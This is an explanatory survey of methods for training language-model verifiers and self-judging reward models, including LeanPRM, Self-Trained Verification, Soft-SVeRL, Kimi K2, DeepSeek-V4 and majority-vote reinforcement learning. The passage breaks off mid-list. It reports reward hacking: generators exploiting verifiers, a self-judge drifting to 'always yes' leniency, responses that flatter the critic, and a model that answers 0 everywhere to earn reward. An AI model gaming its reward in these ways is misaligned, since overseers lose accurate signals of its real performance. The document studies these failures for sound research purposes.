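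Lean then checked the steps in order. Each step before the first failure got the label "correct", and the failing step and all later ones got "incorrect". A Lean step can fail because of its syntax even when the mathematics is right, so a second model call read the error message, tried once to repair the syntax and classified the failure. Filtering left 10,634 proofs with 152,005 steps, labelled without human grading.

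Lean's labels are much more reliable when it accepts a proof than when it rejects one. The team had Claude Opus 5 audit a sample of unfiltered proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed only one of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Most of this disagreement came from steps that failed for formal reasons, so the team removed those kinds of failure. Even in the two largest groups that remained, the judge considered 26 of 60 rejected steps sound. Training on such labels probably makes a verifier too strict, which is safer than making it too lenient because a generator gains more from faults the verifier accepts than from good steps it rejects.

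The verifier reads only the prose and labels every step. For a proof with an error, its reward is based on the share of correct steps it accepts multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it rejects. Suppose the last two of six steps are wrong. Accepting all six earns nothing, because the second share is zero. Rejecting only the last step gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. This product has a weight of 0.7, and a correct verdict on the whole proof adds 0.3, for a total of 0.65. Like RL Tango's reweighting, the product stops the verifier from earning reward by giving every step the same label.

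The table compares versions of Qwen3-4B after equal amounts of training on different data. PRM800K is a large set of solutions in which people labelled each step. The tests use different measures, but a higher score is always better.

| Training | LeanPRM's own test | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 37.1 | 53.8 | 74.3 |
| Solving problems with known answers | 48.3 | 33.6 | 52.4 | 71.2 |
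| Human step labels (PRM800K) | 60.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 | 83.0 |
| Lean step labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 74.9 |

LeanPRM's own test measures the percentage of proofs in which the model labels every step correctly. The test proofs come from the same source as the training data, so the gains on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, where people graded the proofs, are better evidence. Training on human labels gave better results on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. The team didn't train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from Lean and how much from training on proofs.

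Training the model to solve problems raised its accuracy on them from 30.0% to 47.5% but didn't improve its checking. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' results for their smaller models.

The Lean-trained verifier is still only slightly better than chance at choosing proofs. When it picked one of 16 human-graded proofs of an IMO-level problem, the proof was correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. Larger commercial models scored far higher on IMO-GradingBench, between 80.7 and 85.4, without any special training.

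Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues didn't train their verifier together with a proof writer, and they leave its use as a reward model to future work. Combining their verifier with DeepSeek's cycle would address the weakest part of automatic labelling, because Lean can reject a faulty step that every analysis by DeepSeek's verifier has missed. The proof writer would have to write each step in Lean as well as in prose, and the two versions would have to match. In LeanPRM, a language model checks that they do.

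## Self-Trained Verification: learning to find flaws from reference solutions

DeepSeek trained its verifier to describe faults using expert grades, which are expensive, and LeanPRM's labels required a formal version of every step. A correct worked solution is simpler, and many problems already come with one. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Chen Henry Wu and Aditi Raghunathan, Carnegie Mellon University, May 2026) uses these reference solutions to train a verifier that writes criticism.

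An answer key shows that a solution is wrong but not where, so it can't teach a verifier to give the good reasons a generator needs to revise its work. DeepSeekMath-V2 dealt with this by training a meta-verifier on human grades. Wu and Raghunathan wanted to avoid human grading altogether.

### Learning from a better-informed copy

Self-Trained Verification (STV) is based on the assumption that a model finds faults more easily when it can compare an attempt with a correct solution. One base model plays two roles, "teacher" and "student". Both are given the problem and the attempt, but only the teacher is given the reference solution. Each produces a verdict, accept or reject, and written feedback. Training makes the student's output resemble the teacher's, and only the student is needed afterwards.

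The obvious approach, fine-tuning the student on the teacher's feedback, gave no improvement. Wu and Raghunathan think this is because the student is trained only on text the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, and it has had no relevant training once that text differs from what the teacher would have written.

They therefore used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the feedback and the teacher gives its own probabilities for each next token. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the student's and teacher's distributions from their midpoint and is zero when the two distributions match.

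Suppose that, when writing its verdict, the student gives "correct" a probability of 0.8 and "incorrect" 0.2. The teacher, which has seen the reference, gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The midpoint is 0.45 and 0.55, and the divergence is 0.28. If training moves the student to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence falls to 0.10. The same comparison applies to the words that explain the fault, so the student gets a correction at every token instead of a single reward at the end.

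A second term in the loss uses reinforcement learning to reward the student when its verdict matches the answer key, while the reference solution guides its explanation.

### A wrong solution that the untrained verifier accepted

In one test problem, the first 2,020 terms of a sequence are the integers from 1 to 2,020, and every later term is the average of the 2,020 terms before it. The task is to find the limit of the sequence, rounded down.

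The generator took the limit to be the average of the first 2,020 terms, 1,010.5, and answered 1,010. This is wrong because those terms don't count equally. The first term enters only one later average, while the 2,020th enters 2,020 of them. In a shorter version that starts with 1 and 2, where each later term is the average of the previous two, the sequence continues 1.5, 1.75, 1.625 and approaches 5/3, not the plain average of 1.5. Weighting each starting term by the number of averages it enters gives the right limit, which for the original problem is (2 × 2,020 + 1)/3 = 1,347.

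The untrained verifier accepted the answer of 1,010. The STV verifier rejected it and identified the faulty assumption that the limit equals the average of the first 2,020 terms. It attributed the error to the "recursive averaging process" but didn't mention unequal weights or show how to find the limit. This feedback would direct the generator to the step it should reconsider, but the generator would still have to work out the mathematics.

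Not all the trained verifier's feedback is this good. On a problem about a watch that loses time, it objected to the generator's elapsed time of 140 hours, then calculated 140 hours itself. The untrained verifier did worse. It first rejected the wrong answer, then declared it correct.

### How much a reference solution helps

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, measured how well models find errors when they can see a reference. They collected wrong solutions to logic puzzles and competition mathematics problems from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and used other models to mark the errors. Qwen3-8B, the model Wu and Raghunathan used, quoted a passage within five sentences of a marked error in 22% to 27% of the solutions. GPT-5.2 did so in 57% to 67%. Part of the difference came from formatting mistakes and paraphrased quotations, but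 an 8-billion-parameter teacher probably points to the wrong place much of the time. It can still be useful if it does better than the student.

The same team found that a model given the reference barely reacted to errors when it only assigned probabilities to the words of a solution. It did much better when asked to write a critique, because writing one makes it search for the error. STV's teacher also only assigns probabilities, but to the words of a critique, so the text it scores is already about what went wrong. This may be why STV can work where scoring the solution fails.

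Feedback written with a reference solution in view can also be a poor training example. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, had earlier trained a 72-billion-parameter critic on feedback it had written this way. In some of this feedback, the model approved every step and then rejected the final answer because it differed from the reference. Such feedback can't teach a critic to find errors when it doesn't have the reference. The team therefore had the critic correct each solution as well, and kept only the critiques whose corrections passed a check by the same model without the reference. In a smaller experiment, leaving out this filter lowered the score for locating errors from 40.2 to 37.2.

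Tang and colleagues trained their critic with ordinary fine-tuning, which failed in the STV experiments. The share of deliberately incorrect solutions that the critic judged and corrected successfully rose from 39.7% to 50.0%, but on solutions by the model it was trained from, the share rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%. A self-improving model needs to get better at judging and correcting its own solutions, so these results contradict the STV results less than they seem to.

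### Revising hard problems with a fixed generator

Wu and Raghunathan first tested the verifier without training the generator. The generator answered each problem, the verifier gave a verdict and feedback, and the generator revised any rejected answer, for up to 20 rounds. Both models were versions of Qwen3-8B. The test used two sets of about 150 competition-style mathematics problems. On the "hardest" set, the original model had failed all 32 attempts at each problem, and on the "hard" set it had succeeded in fewer than 20%. They removed test problems that closely resembled any training problem.

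With the STV verifier, final accuracy reached 5.5% on the hardest set, about double the result with an untrained verifier. On the hard set, it rose from 20.6% to 27.4%. Qwen3-32B, a model four times larger, scored 2.7% and 17.8% on these sets in single attempts. A 4-billion-parameter STV verifier reached 26.4% on the hard set, almost as high as the 8-billion one.

A verifier trained only to give correct verdicts helped much less. Using GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's meta-verifier to grade the verifier's feedback during training also had little effect. That isn't a real test of DeepSeek's method, because GPT-5.2 hadn't been trained on expert grades of critiques. Besides reference solutions, the results of revision can also help overcome the limits of verdict rewards. *RefCritic* (2025) used these results as part of a critic's reward, and the critic learned to locate errors well without labels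 for individual steps.

Wu and Raghunathan separated the effect of written feedback from that of verdicts by giving the generator perfect verdicts and varying only the feedback. On the hard set, the untrained verifier's feedback raised final accuracy by 5.2 points over simply telling the generator that its solution appeared to be wrong, and STV's feedback raised it by another 3.2. STV's full advantage over the untrained verifier was 6.8 points, so better feedback may account for roughly half of it and better verdicts for the rest.

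The verifier's verdicts matter because revision stops at the first acceptance. With the untrained verifier, scores rose from round to round while accuracy stayed flat. This resembles the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured, but here the generator was not being trained, and repeated revision alone produced wrong answers that received higher scores. At the same acceptance rate, the answers STV accepted were three to five times as likely to be right as those the untrained verifier accepted.

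The largest gains came on science questions. On the hardest set, accuracy was 1.5% without verification, 2.1% with an untrained verifier and 21.0% with STV. These results may exaggerate the value of the verifier's explanations. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same benchmark and describes its questions as multiple-choice. If a model always picks the same wrong option, a rejection without an explanation is enough to make it try another.

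### Verifier-in-the-loop training

Wu and Raghunathan next trained the generator to use the feedback. They began with ordinary reinforcement learning against the answer key and continued until the generator stopped improving. They then trained an STV verifier, starting from a copy of this generator, froze the verifier, and resumed training the generator inside the revision loop. They call this last stage verifier-in-the-loop training.

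In each training episode, the generator answers a problem, receives feedback, revises its answer and repeats. It earns a reward only if its final answer matches the answer key. The verifier's verdict isn't part of the reward, so getting the verifier to accept a wrong answer earns nothing. This removes the main incentive that led generators to exploit their verifiers in earlier examples. Bad feedback can still waste a revision or lead the generator to abandon a correct answer.

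The two roles therefore trained in turn, for only one round. The verifier learned from the generator's attempts, and then the generator learned from the verifier's feedback. RL Tango's models alternated throughout training.

The generator's first attempts improved even though training rewarded only its last attempt. Without feedback, accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest mathematics set and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard set. The same amount of additional ordinary reinforcement learning gave no improvement. With up to 20 rounds of revision, the new generator reached 27.3% on the hardest set, compared with 16.1% for the generator that had continued ordinary training.

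### Almost the same gain from the generator's own feedback

A control experiment suggests that the better first attempts did not come from the trained verifier. In this version, the generator wrote its own feedback, and no model saw a reference solution. Another version used the references by having the generator continue from the first half of a correct solution during training. The table combines the two mathematics sets.

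| Training | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Continuing from half of a reference solution | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| Revision loop with the generator's own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Revision loop with the STV verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The loop with the generator's own feedback gave 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained on first attempts, and the trained verifier added only 1.4. With roughly 300 test problems, a difference that small could change considerably if the team repeated the training. The project page for *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* also attributes most of the training gain to the loop itself.

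Revising with mediocre feedback may help so much because it gives the generator more chances to earn a reward. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time in one attempt and 15% of the time after several revisions, all eight single attempts in a group will fail 66% of the time, compared with 27% for eight revision loops. When all eight fail, GRPO provides no training signal. The generator may also learn to reconsider its work before giving a first answer, much as Chen and colleagues' models became better at recovering from errors after verification training.

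A version with no real feedback, only an instruction to try again, would show whether the criticism mattered at all during training. Wu and Raghunathan tested bare verdicts only with a generator that was not being trained. In a small experiment on 320 logic puzzles, Maniparambil and colleagues also found that the quality of criticism made little difference to training. Training a model with its own critiques produced most of the gain that GPT-5.2's critiques produced, although both critics could see the reference.

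The STV verifier's advantage was larger after 20 rounds, at 3.9 points. But the two systems also used different feedback during the test, so this figure combines any benefit from training with the benefit of having a better verifier during the test. Testing the self-trained generator with the STV verifier would separate the two.

### The limits of one round and of reference solutions

Wu and Raghunathan propose repeating the cycle, training the next verifier on the better generator's harder attempts, but they ran only one iteration. The frozen verifier was still useful after that iteration, since revision raised the new generator's accuracy on the hardest set from 14.7% to 27.3%. It is unknown whether the verifier's error rate had begun to rise, as it did for the frozen verifiers in earlier experiments.

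The nearest evidence on repeating the cycle covers only the critic's half. Tang and colleagues trained their critic for three rounds, each time using the improved critic to write the next set of training feedback, and it improved in every round. But they didn't train a generator, so the critic never had to judge one that was changing. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a full cycle for open-ended writing tasks. It alternates between updating the critic and the generator, and rewards a criticism only if it identifies a real weakness, the generator acts on it and the targeted aspect improves.

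It is also uncertain how much of STV's benefit comes from the content of the references. Adhinarta and colleagues examined two related methods that train a model to write solutions by imitating a copy of itself, the teacher, that is given extra information. In one, the reference solution hardly changed the teacher's probabilities, and most of the benefit came from copying the reasoning style of a model in "thinking" mode. The other improved results on the programming problems used in training but lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on new ones by 2.5 points, while GRPO raised it by 3.7. STV trains a verifier instead, and its gains did appear on new problems. Giving STV's teacher a reference solution to a different problem would test whether the content matters.

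A reference solution contains much more information than a final answer, but it shows only one way to solve the problem. A teacher might object to a valid step simply because the reference takes another route. The reward for correct verdicts discourages rejecting the whole solution for that reason, but it doesn't correct the teacher's explanation. Tang and colleagues addressed this by including pairs of different correct solutions in the training data, so the critic also practised approving work that didn't match its reference.

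Reference solutions are also scarcest where a better verifier would be most valuable. Textbooks and competitions supply them for solved problems, so open research problems have none. STV's trained verifier can still check an attempt at an open problem, but it has to rely on what it learned from solved ones.

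## Soft-SVeRL and Kimi K2: a model as its own judge, corrected by labelled examples

Many everyday requests also lack reference solutions because they have too many acceptable answers to list. One example is a request for exactly three bullet points about Paris that don't use the word "travel". Developers can have a separate model judge the responses, but that takes extra computation and requires a capable judge. They can also have the model judge its own responses, but then they need a way to keep its judgments from becoming too generous.

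Dash, Clavier and colleagues at the AI company Cohere tested self-judging in *Soft-SVeRL* (2026). They used requests whose requirements a program can check exactly, such as length limits, formats and forbidden words. A language model's judgements supplied the reward, while the program measured how well the trained model followed instructions. This let the team see when reward and accuracy diverged, which is impossible on tasks without an exact check.

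### Judging a response item by item

Before training, another model, DeepSeek-R1, turned each request into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, usually five to eight. A good checklist for the Paris request covers whether the response has exactly three bullet points, whether each is about Paris and whether the response avoids the word "travel". The judge answers each question separately, and the basic reward is the share of "yes" answers. A response that meets two of the three requirements earns 2/3, whereas under a single pass-or-fail verdict it would earn nothing, the same as a response that meets none.

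Single requirements are also easier to judge than whole responses. Dash and colleagues measured this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. When it judged whole responses, it accepted 47.7% of the correct ones and 33.8% of the incorrect ones, so T − F was 0.14. When it judged one requirement at a time, the rates were 87.3% and 28.3%, so T − F was 0.59.

Partial credit cancels much of this improvement. Suppose a checklist has five items and the judge makes independent errors at these rates. A perfect response scores 0.87 on average, and a response that misses one requirement scores 0.76. The difference of 0.12 is slightly smaller than the 0.14 between correct and incorrect responses under a single verdict. But the checklist reward averages five judgements, so its standard deviation is about 0.15, compared with almost 0.5 for a single verdict. The generator therefore gets a signal of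 similar size with a third of the noise. If the judge often makes the same mistake on several items, the noise falls by less.

When GPT-OSS-20B served as a separate judge during training, checklists gave 84.2% accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with checkable instructions, while single verdicts gave 80.8%. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, single verdicts did slightly better than checklists, at 85.6% against 85.0%, even though their measured T − F was only 0.26. Dash and colleagues suggest that T − F understates this judge's value because a judge of whole responses also considers their content. In their example, a user asks for two science fiction books and a fixed closing phrase. The program accepts any two listed items, while a judge might reject the response because it classes *1984* as political fiction. The program counts that rejection as an error, although it could still be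 useful in training.

### Earning more by judging more leniently

A generator with a separate judge can raise its reward only by writing responses that the judge scores higher. When the same weights produce both the responses and the verdicts, training can also raise the reward by making the verdicts more lenient.

Suppose a model's responses satisfy 40% of the checklist items, and the model accepts 90% of the satisfied items and 30% of the unsatisfied ones. Its average reward is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. If its responses improve until they satisfy 60% of the items, the reward rises to 0.66. The reward also rises to 0.66 if the responses stay the same but the model starts accepting 50% of the unsatisfied items.

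The same two routes appear in the gradient, the direction in which training would change the weights θ to raise the expected reward. If π(y) is the probability of writing response y and r(y) is the model's own score for it, and both depend on θ, then

∇E[r(y)] = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇r(y)]

The first term makes high-scoring responses more probable, and the second raises the scores of responses the model already writes. Even if the training code leaves out the second term, each update to the generator also changes the judge, and nothing in the reward prevents the judge from becoming more lenient.

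At the extreme, the model answers "yes" to every question about every response. The reward is perfect and T and F are both 1, but the verdicts contain no information. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse. RL Tango's verifier collapsed in the opposite direction, to "always incorrect".

The team demonstrated the problem by training Command R7B, a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, on prompts from a set of 56,339. After 400 steps of training on its own verdicts, the model's IFEval score had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%, while its measured reward had improved.

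A weak judge can't fully explain the fall. In another run, the judge was a frozen copy of the initial model, and the generator scored 73.8% after 200 steps, almost exactly its starting score. That run was shorter, so the comparison is imperfect. But it suggests that the initial model was too poor a judge to improve the generator, and that the score fell in the first run because the judge and generator shared weights.

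The final state of the collapse can't explain the drop in accuracy either. Once every response gets the same score, GRPO has no training signal, so accuracy should stop changing. The damage probably happens earlier, while the judge still ranks some responses above others but increasingly for bad reasons. Changes to the judge may also make the model worse at writing responses, since both roles use the same weights.

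### Three ways to hold the judge in place

Dash and colleagues designed Soft-SVeRL, a version of self-judging, to prevent the collapse. The model judges each checklist item several times, and an item passes if at least 75% of the votes are "yes". A response that passes every item earns a reward of 1. Any other response earns the share of items it passed multiplied by β, a constant that sets the amount of partial credit. Training then adds three corrections.

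The first is a fixed set of labelled examples, each containing a request, a response, a checklist item and the correct verdict. The model earns a reward when its verdict matches the label. These examples are the anchor, because their labels don't depend on the model's current judgements.

The model also trains as a judge on its own recent responses, which contain the kinds of mistake it currently makes. These responses have no outside labels, so the votes serve as labels when they are fairly decisive. An item with at least 75% "yes" votes is labelled "satisfied", one with at most 37.5% is labelled "not satisfied", and training ignores the rest. With eight votes, a positive label takes at least six "yes" votes and a negative one at least five "no" votes. The rule is stricter for positive labels because wrongly accepting an item inflates the reward.

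The last correction is a penalty on "yes" votes for responses that failed at least one item. It directly opposes the drift towards leniency, and it reuses votes the model has already produced. The combined objective is

J(θ) = J_gen(θ) + λ_v J_ver(θ) − λ_p J_part(θ)

J_gen is the reward for writing responses, J_ver is the reward for matching labels, and J_part is the rate of "yes" votes on the failed responses. The weights λ_v and λ_p set the strength of the corrections.

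Suppose a response to the Paris request has three bullet points about Paris but uses the word "travel". The three items get seven, six and two "yes" votes out of eight, so the first two pass and the third fails. With β = 0.5, the response earns 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.33. The votes are decisive enough for all three items to become training examples, and all three labels are correct. The penalty then applies to all 15 "yes" votes, although 13 were right.

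The penalty is therefore imprecise, and a large λ_p can teach the model to reject good work. The labels taken from votes can also be wrong. If the model always misreads a certain kind of requirement, all eight votes may be "yes" when the answer is "no", and the next update reinforces the mistake. The outside labels can correct this error if they cover that kind of requirement. Self-rewarding models trained without outside labels lack this correction.

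### Modest gains over 100 steps

The table compares self-judging with separate judges and with rewards from the exact program.

| Training | Steps | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.89% |
| Self-judging without corrections | 400 | 55.1% |
| Self-judging with labelled examples, three votes and λ_p = 0.5 | 100 | 74.77% |
| Penalty reduced to λ_p = 0.1 | 100 | 75.56% |
| Recent responses added | 100 | 76.27% |
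| Eight votes instead of three | 100 | 77.02% |
| Separate judge, GPT-OSS-20B | 500 | 84.20% |
| Separate judge, GPT-OSS-120B | 500 | 85.00% |
| Exact program | 500 | 88.92% |

The corrected model improved by 3.1 points. Each change in the recipe added 0.7 to 0.8 points, or about four of the benchmark's 541 prompts, so the evidence for any single change is weak. Dash and colleagues also tried several learning rates for each setting and reported the best run.

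Training time explains some of the gap between self-judging and the other methods, but probably not most of it. After 200 steps, the generators with separate judges had already reached 82.4% and 84.0%, and the one trained with the exact program had reached 87.2%.

A more important open question is whether the corrected models would slowly drift towards leniency with longer training. The corrected runs show that self-judging can improve a model at first, but they lasted only 100 steps, while the uncorrected model's fall was measured at step 400. Dash and colleagues name longer training and larger models as the next things to test.

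Soft-SVeRL also gets outside help from DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the checklists. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, accuracy after 200 steps was 82.4% with R1's checklists, 75.1% with checklists written by the initial Command R7B model, and 85.9% with the true requirements stored with the training data. Checklist quality therefore mattered a lot even when the judge was a separate and stronger model. A model that wrote its own checklists and also answered them would probably do worse than the table suggests.

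Checklists suit requests that break down into separate requirements. They are harder to write for a short story, which can meet every listed requirement and still be dull.

### Kimi K2: learning to judge from checkable tasks

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, applied self-judging to this harder kind of task in Kimi K2, an open model from July 2025. The model has about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on these tasks together with mathematics, logic and programming tasks, which have answers or tests that a computer can check. For creative writing and open-ended questions, Kimi K2 itself provides the reward, in a role Moonshot calls the critic.

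Moonshot first taught the model to judge by fine-tuning it on collections of preferences, some public and some its own. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to an open-ended prompt, and the critic ranks them by comparing them in pairs. It follows three sets of written criteria, or rubrics:

- Core rubrics cover clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone.
- Prescriptive rubrics forbid specific tricks. A response may not open by praising the user or the question, and it may not explain why it is a good response.
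- Human annotators wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of request.

Without the rule against self-justification, a generator could raise its score by persuading the critic. Moonshot can make some rubrics mandatory, but the critic may weigh the others against its own preferences.

Those preferences could drift as the model trains, so Moonshot keeps updating the critic on the model's latest attempts at the checkable tasks. An answer key can show, for example, which of two solutions to a mathematics problem the critic should have preferred. In its announcement of Kimi K2, Moonshot describes this as a way to use rewards that a computer can check to improve estimates of rewards that can't be checked.

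Soft-SVeRL's labels cover the same kinds of requirement that the model judges when it sets the reward. Kimi K2 also uses labelled examples to correct its critic, but they cover mathematics and code, while the critic's judgements set the reward for stories and advice. Kimi K2's method works only if the critic's accuracy on mathematics and code carries over to these other tasks.

### Does accuracy in judging carry over?

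Some of the skill learned from judging solutions plausibly carries over to judging essays, since both require reading the request carefully, noticing contradictions and rejecting fluent nonsense. Updating the critic on current attempts also exposes it to the way the model now writes.

But checkable tasks can't correct a bias that doesn't make the critic less accurate on them. Suppose the critic rates confident wording more highly, and correct mathematics solutions usually sound more confident than incorrect ones. Training on mathematics would then reinforce the bias, and the critic would apply it to questions where confidence is unrelated to quality.

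Moonshot acknowledges a bias of this kind but attributes it to the rubrics, which discourage disclaimers and hedging and favour a single clear answer. The critic may therefore prefer assertive responses even to ambiguous questions, and the model may sometimes overstate its certainty as a result. Checking answers against a mathematics answer key would not reveal this problem.

There is better evidence for transfer between related tasks. LeanPRM's verifier learned from formally checked steps and got better at judging human-graded proofs, but both tasks were mathematical. Dash and colleagues found transfer between more distant tasks. They trained Command R7B on instructions alone, with separate judges, and its MATH-500 score rose from 87.6% to as much as 90.2%. However, the model got better at solving problems, while Kimi K2's method depends on transfer in judging answers.

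A more accurate judge may not provide a better reward. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained generators with 4 billion parameters against judges of the same size, and rated the results on an Elo scale. When the judge answered without reasoning first, training it raised the generator's peak rating from 476 to 961. When the judge reasoned first, the trained judge's generator peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, while the untrained judge's generator was at 542 at that step. In a separate comparison of judges saved at different stages of training, the most accurate judge on fixed tests did not always provide the best reward. Kimi K2's continual updates to its judge might prevent a decline in the generator's performance, but Moonshot reports no test of this.

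Its evidence is the finished model's results on open-ended tasks. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, Kimi K2 had a win rate of 85.0%, compared with 68.5% for Claude Opus 4 and 61.5% for GPT-4.1. On Moonshot's own Chinese test, it won 65.4% of comparisons with ChatGPT-4o and lost 17.0%. In July 2025, it ranked fifth overall and first among open models on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 blind votes by users.

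The users' votes are the most useful of these results because they come from outside the training loop. They make it unlikely that the generator and critic drifted far from what people like. But users may also prefer confident answers, so their votes are a poor test for the bias that Moonshot describes. None of the results isolates the critic's effect. Moonshot gives no figure for the critic's accuracy on open-ended tasks and no comparison with a version whose critic stayed fixed after fine-tuning.

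*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns of joint drift and recommends measuring the accuracy of the feedback separately from the ability of the generator. People would have to judge a sample of the model's current responses at several points in training, which is expensive but much cheaper than having them supply every reward.

### DeepSeek-V4 and other released models

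DeepSeek adopted a similar arrangement for a larger model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) introduced two open models in April, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for each token. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek used a generative reward model, which reasons in writing about a response before scoring it against a rubric. For such tasks, developers have traditionally trained a separate reward model on many human preferences to output a single number.

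The same network writes the responses and acts as the reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. DeepSeek argues that the model's reasoning ability therefore improves its judgements, so a small but diverse set of human annotations is enough. It calls the scores highly robust, but its description of the method includes no measurement of the judge's performance and no comparison with a separate judge.

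DeepSeek's argument is more plausible for V4 than for Command R7B, which was too weak a judge to improve itself. A model that already judges well needs fewer labels to correct it. But strong generators make errors that are harder to detect, and the few human annotations have to cover them. DeepSeekMath-V2, the company's earlier proof writer, used a meta-verifier to penalize invented objections. The description of V4's judge includes neither this check nor a penalty for leniency.

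V4's training also makes the effect of joint training hard to trace. DeepSeek first trained specialist models for different domains, using fine-tuning and then GRPO. It then trained a single model to imitate these specialists through on-policy distillation, the technique that Wu and Raghunathan used to train their verifier. V4's benchmark scores therefore reflect the distillation as well as the quality of the rewards.

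Kimi K2, V4 and Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 show that developers consider joint training practical in models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more. However, the only controlled measurements of a self-judge among these methods come from Cohere's 7-billion-parameter model.

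## CoVerRL: majority votes in place of known answers

Kimi K2 and Soft-SVeRL used labelled examples to keep the model's judgements accurate. A developer who has questions but no labels can instead ask the model each question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. This suits questions with a short final answer, such as a number, because a program can count identical answers. The majority answer serves the same purpose as RL Tango's answer key, but it isn't an independent check because it comes from the generator.

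In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) called this test-time reinforcement learning. The model writes 64 answers to a question, and a program finds the most common one. GRPO then trains on 32 of the answers, with a reward of 1 for those that match the majority and 0 for the rest. The team trained on the benchmark questions themselves, without the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, where training with the true answers gave a similar result.

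### Why wrong votes can still help

The AIME gain is surprising because only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were still correct. When the majority answer is wrong, any other wrong answer correctly earns 0.

This percentage makes the rewards look better than they are. Suppose the model gives 32 answers, of which four agree on a wrong number, two are right and the other 26 are scattered wrong answers. The 26 correctly earn 0, so 81% of the rewards are correct. But the four matching wrong answers earn 1, and the two right answers earn 0. T is 0 and F is 4/30, so training on this question alone would make the model worse.

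Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) give a more convincing explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*: the errors mostly cancel across questions. For the same sampled answers, they compared the update from majority votes with the update from true answers. The differences pointed in unrelated directions from one question to the next, so they largely cancelled in a large batch, while the useful parts of the updates added up.

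Errors with a common pattern don't cancel out. When the team reversed 20% of the true rewards at random, the expected update kept its direction. When they chose which 20% to reverse by answer length, the expected update's cosine similarity with the true update fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

After 20 steps of training on votes, the model's majority answer became right on 13 of 66 hard test problems where it had been wrong, although the model never trained on those problems. But training on true answers worked better. On MATH-500, the majority answer was right for 74.7% of problems before training, 77.2% after training on votes and 84.5% after training on true answers.

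### The consensus trap

Longer training on votes makes the model more certain of whatever it already tends to answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derived how far one round can move the model on a single question. If the majority answer has probability p, the round can raise it to at most

pw / (pw + 1 − p)

where w is greater than 1 and depends on the strength of the KL penalty. With w = 2, each round can double the odds of the majority answer. An answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, 73%, 84%, 91% and 96% over five rounds. If it is right, accuracy on the question rises from 40% to 96%. If it is wrong and the right answer started at 30%, the right answer falls to about 2%.

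Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for questions with two possible answers. If the model is right 60% of the time, increasing the number of samples from 9 to 65 lowers the chance of a wrong majority from 27% to 5%. If it is right only 40% of the time, the same increase raises that chance from 73% to 95%.

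Rewarding agreement makes the answers less varied, and the model grows confident in answers that are consistently wrong. *CoVerRL* calls this the consensus trap. The scattered wrong answers that were correctly denied reward, because they differed from the majority, also disappear. When the team trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority votes, the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 95% to 80%, while the share of majority answers that were correct stayed near 70%.

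He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five kinds of reward based on a model's agreement with itself or its confidence. Even with their most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Training on 128 questions or fewer did not collapse, which may partly explain the early success on small benchmarks such as the AIME.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case. After 846 steps of training on majority votes, a 3-billion-parameter model had learned to answer 0 to every science question. In one response, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. Its other attempts at the question all ended in 0 too, so the response earned full reward.

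### How CoVerRL checks the vote

CoVerRL, which researchers at Zhejiang University and Baidu presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, adds a verifier that reads the reasoning behind the majority answer. One model plays both roles. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to a question, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label.
2. The model checks up to eight of the solutions that reached this answer. If it accepts more than half of them, the question stays in training. Otherwise, the question is dropped for that step.
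3. The model also checks a solution with the rarest answer, giving as many verdicts as it gave on the majority answer. The target verdict is "correct" for the majority answer and "incorrect" for the rarest one.
4. Whenever a verdict is "incorrect", the model writes six revised solutions.
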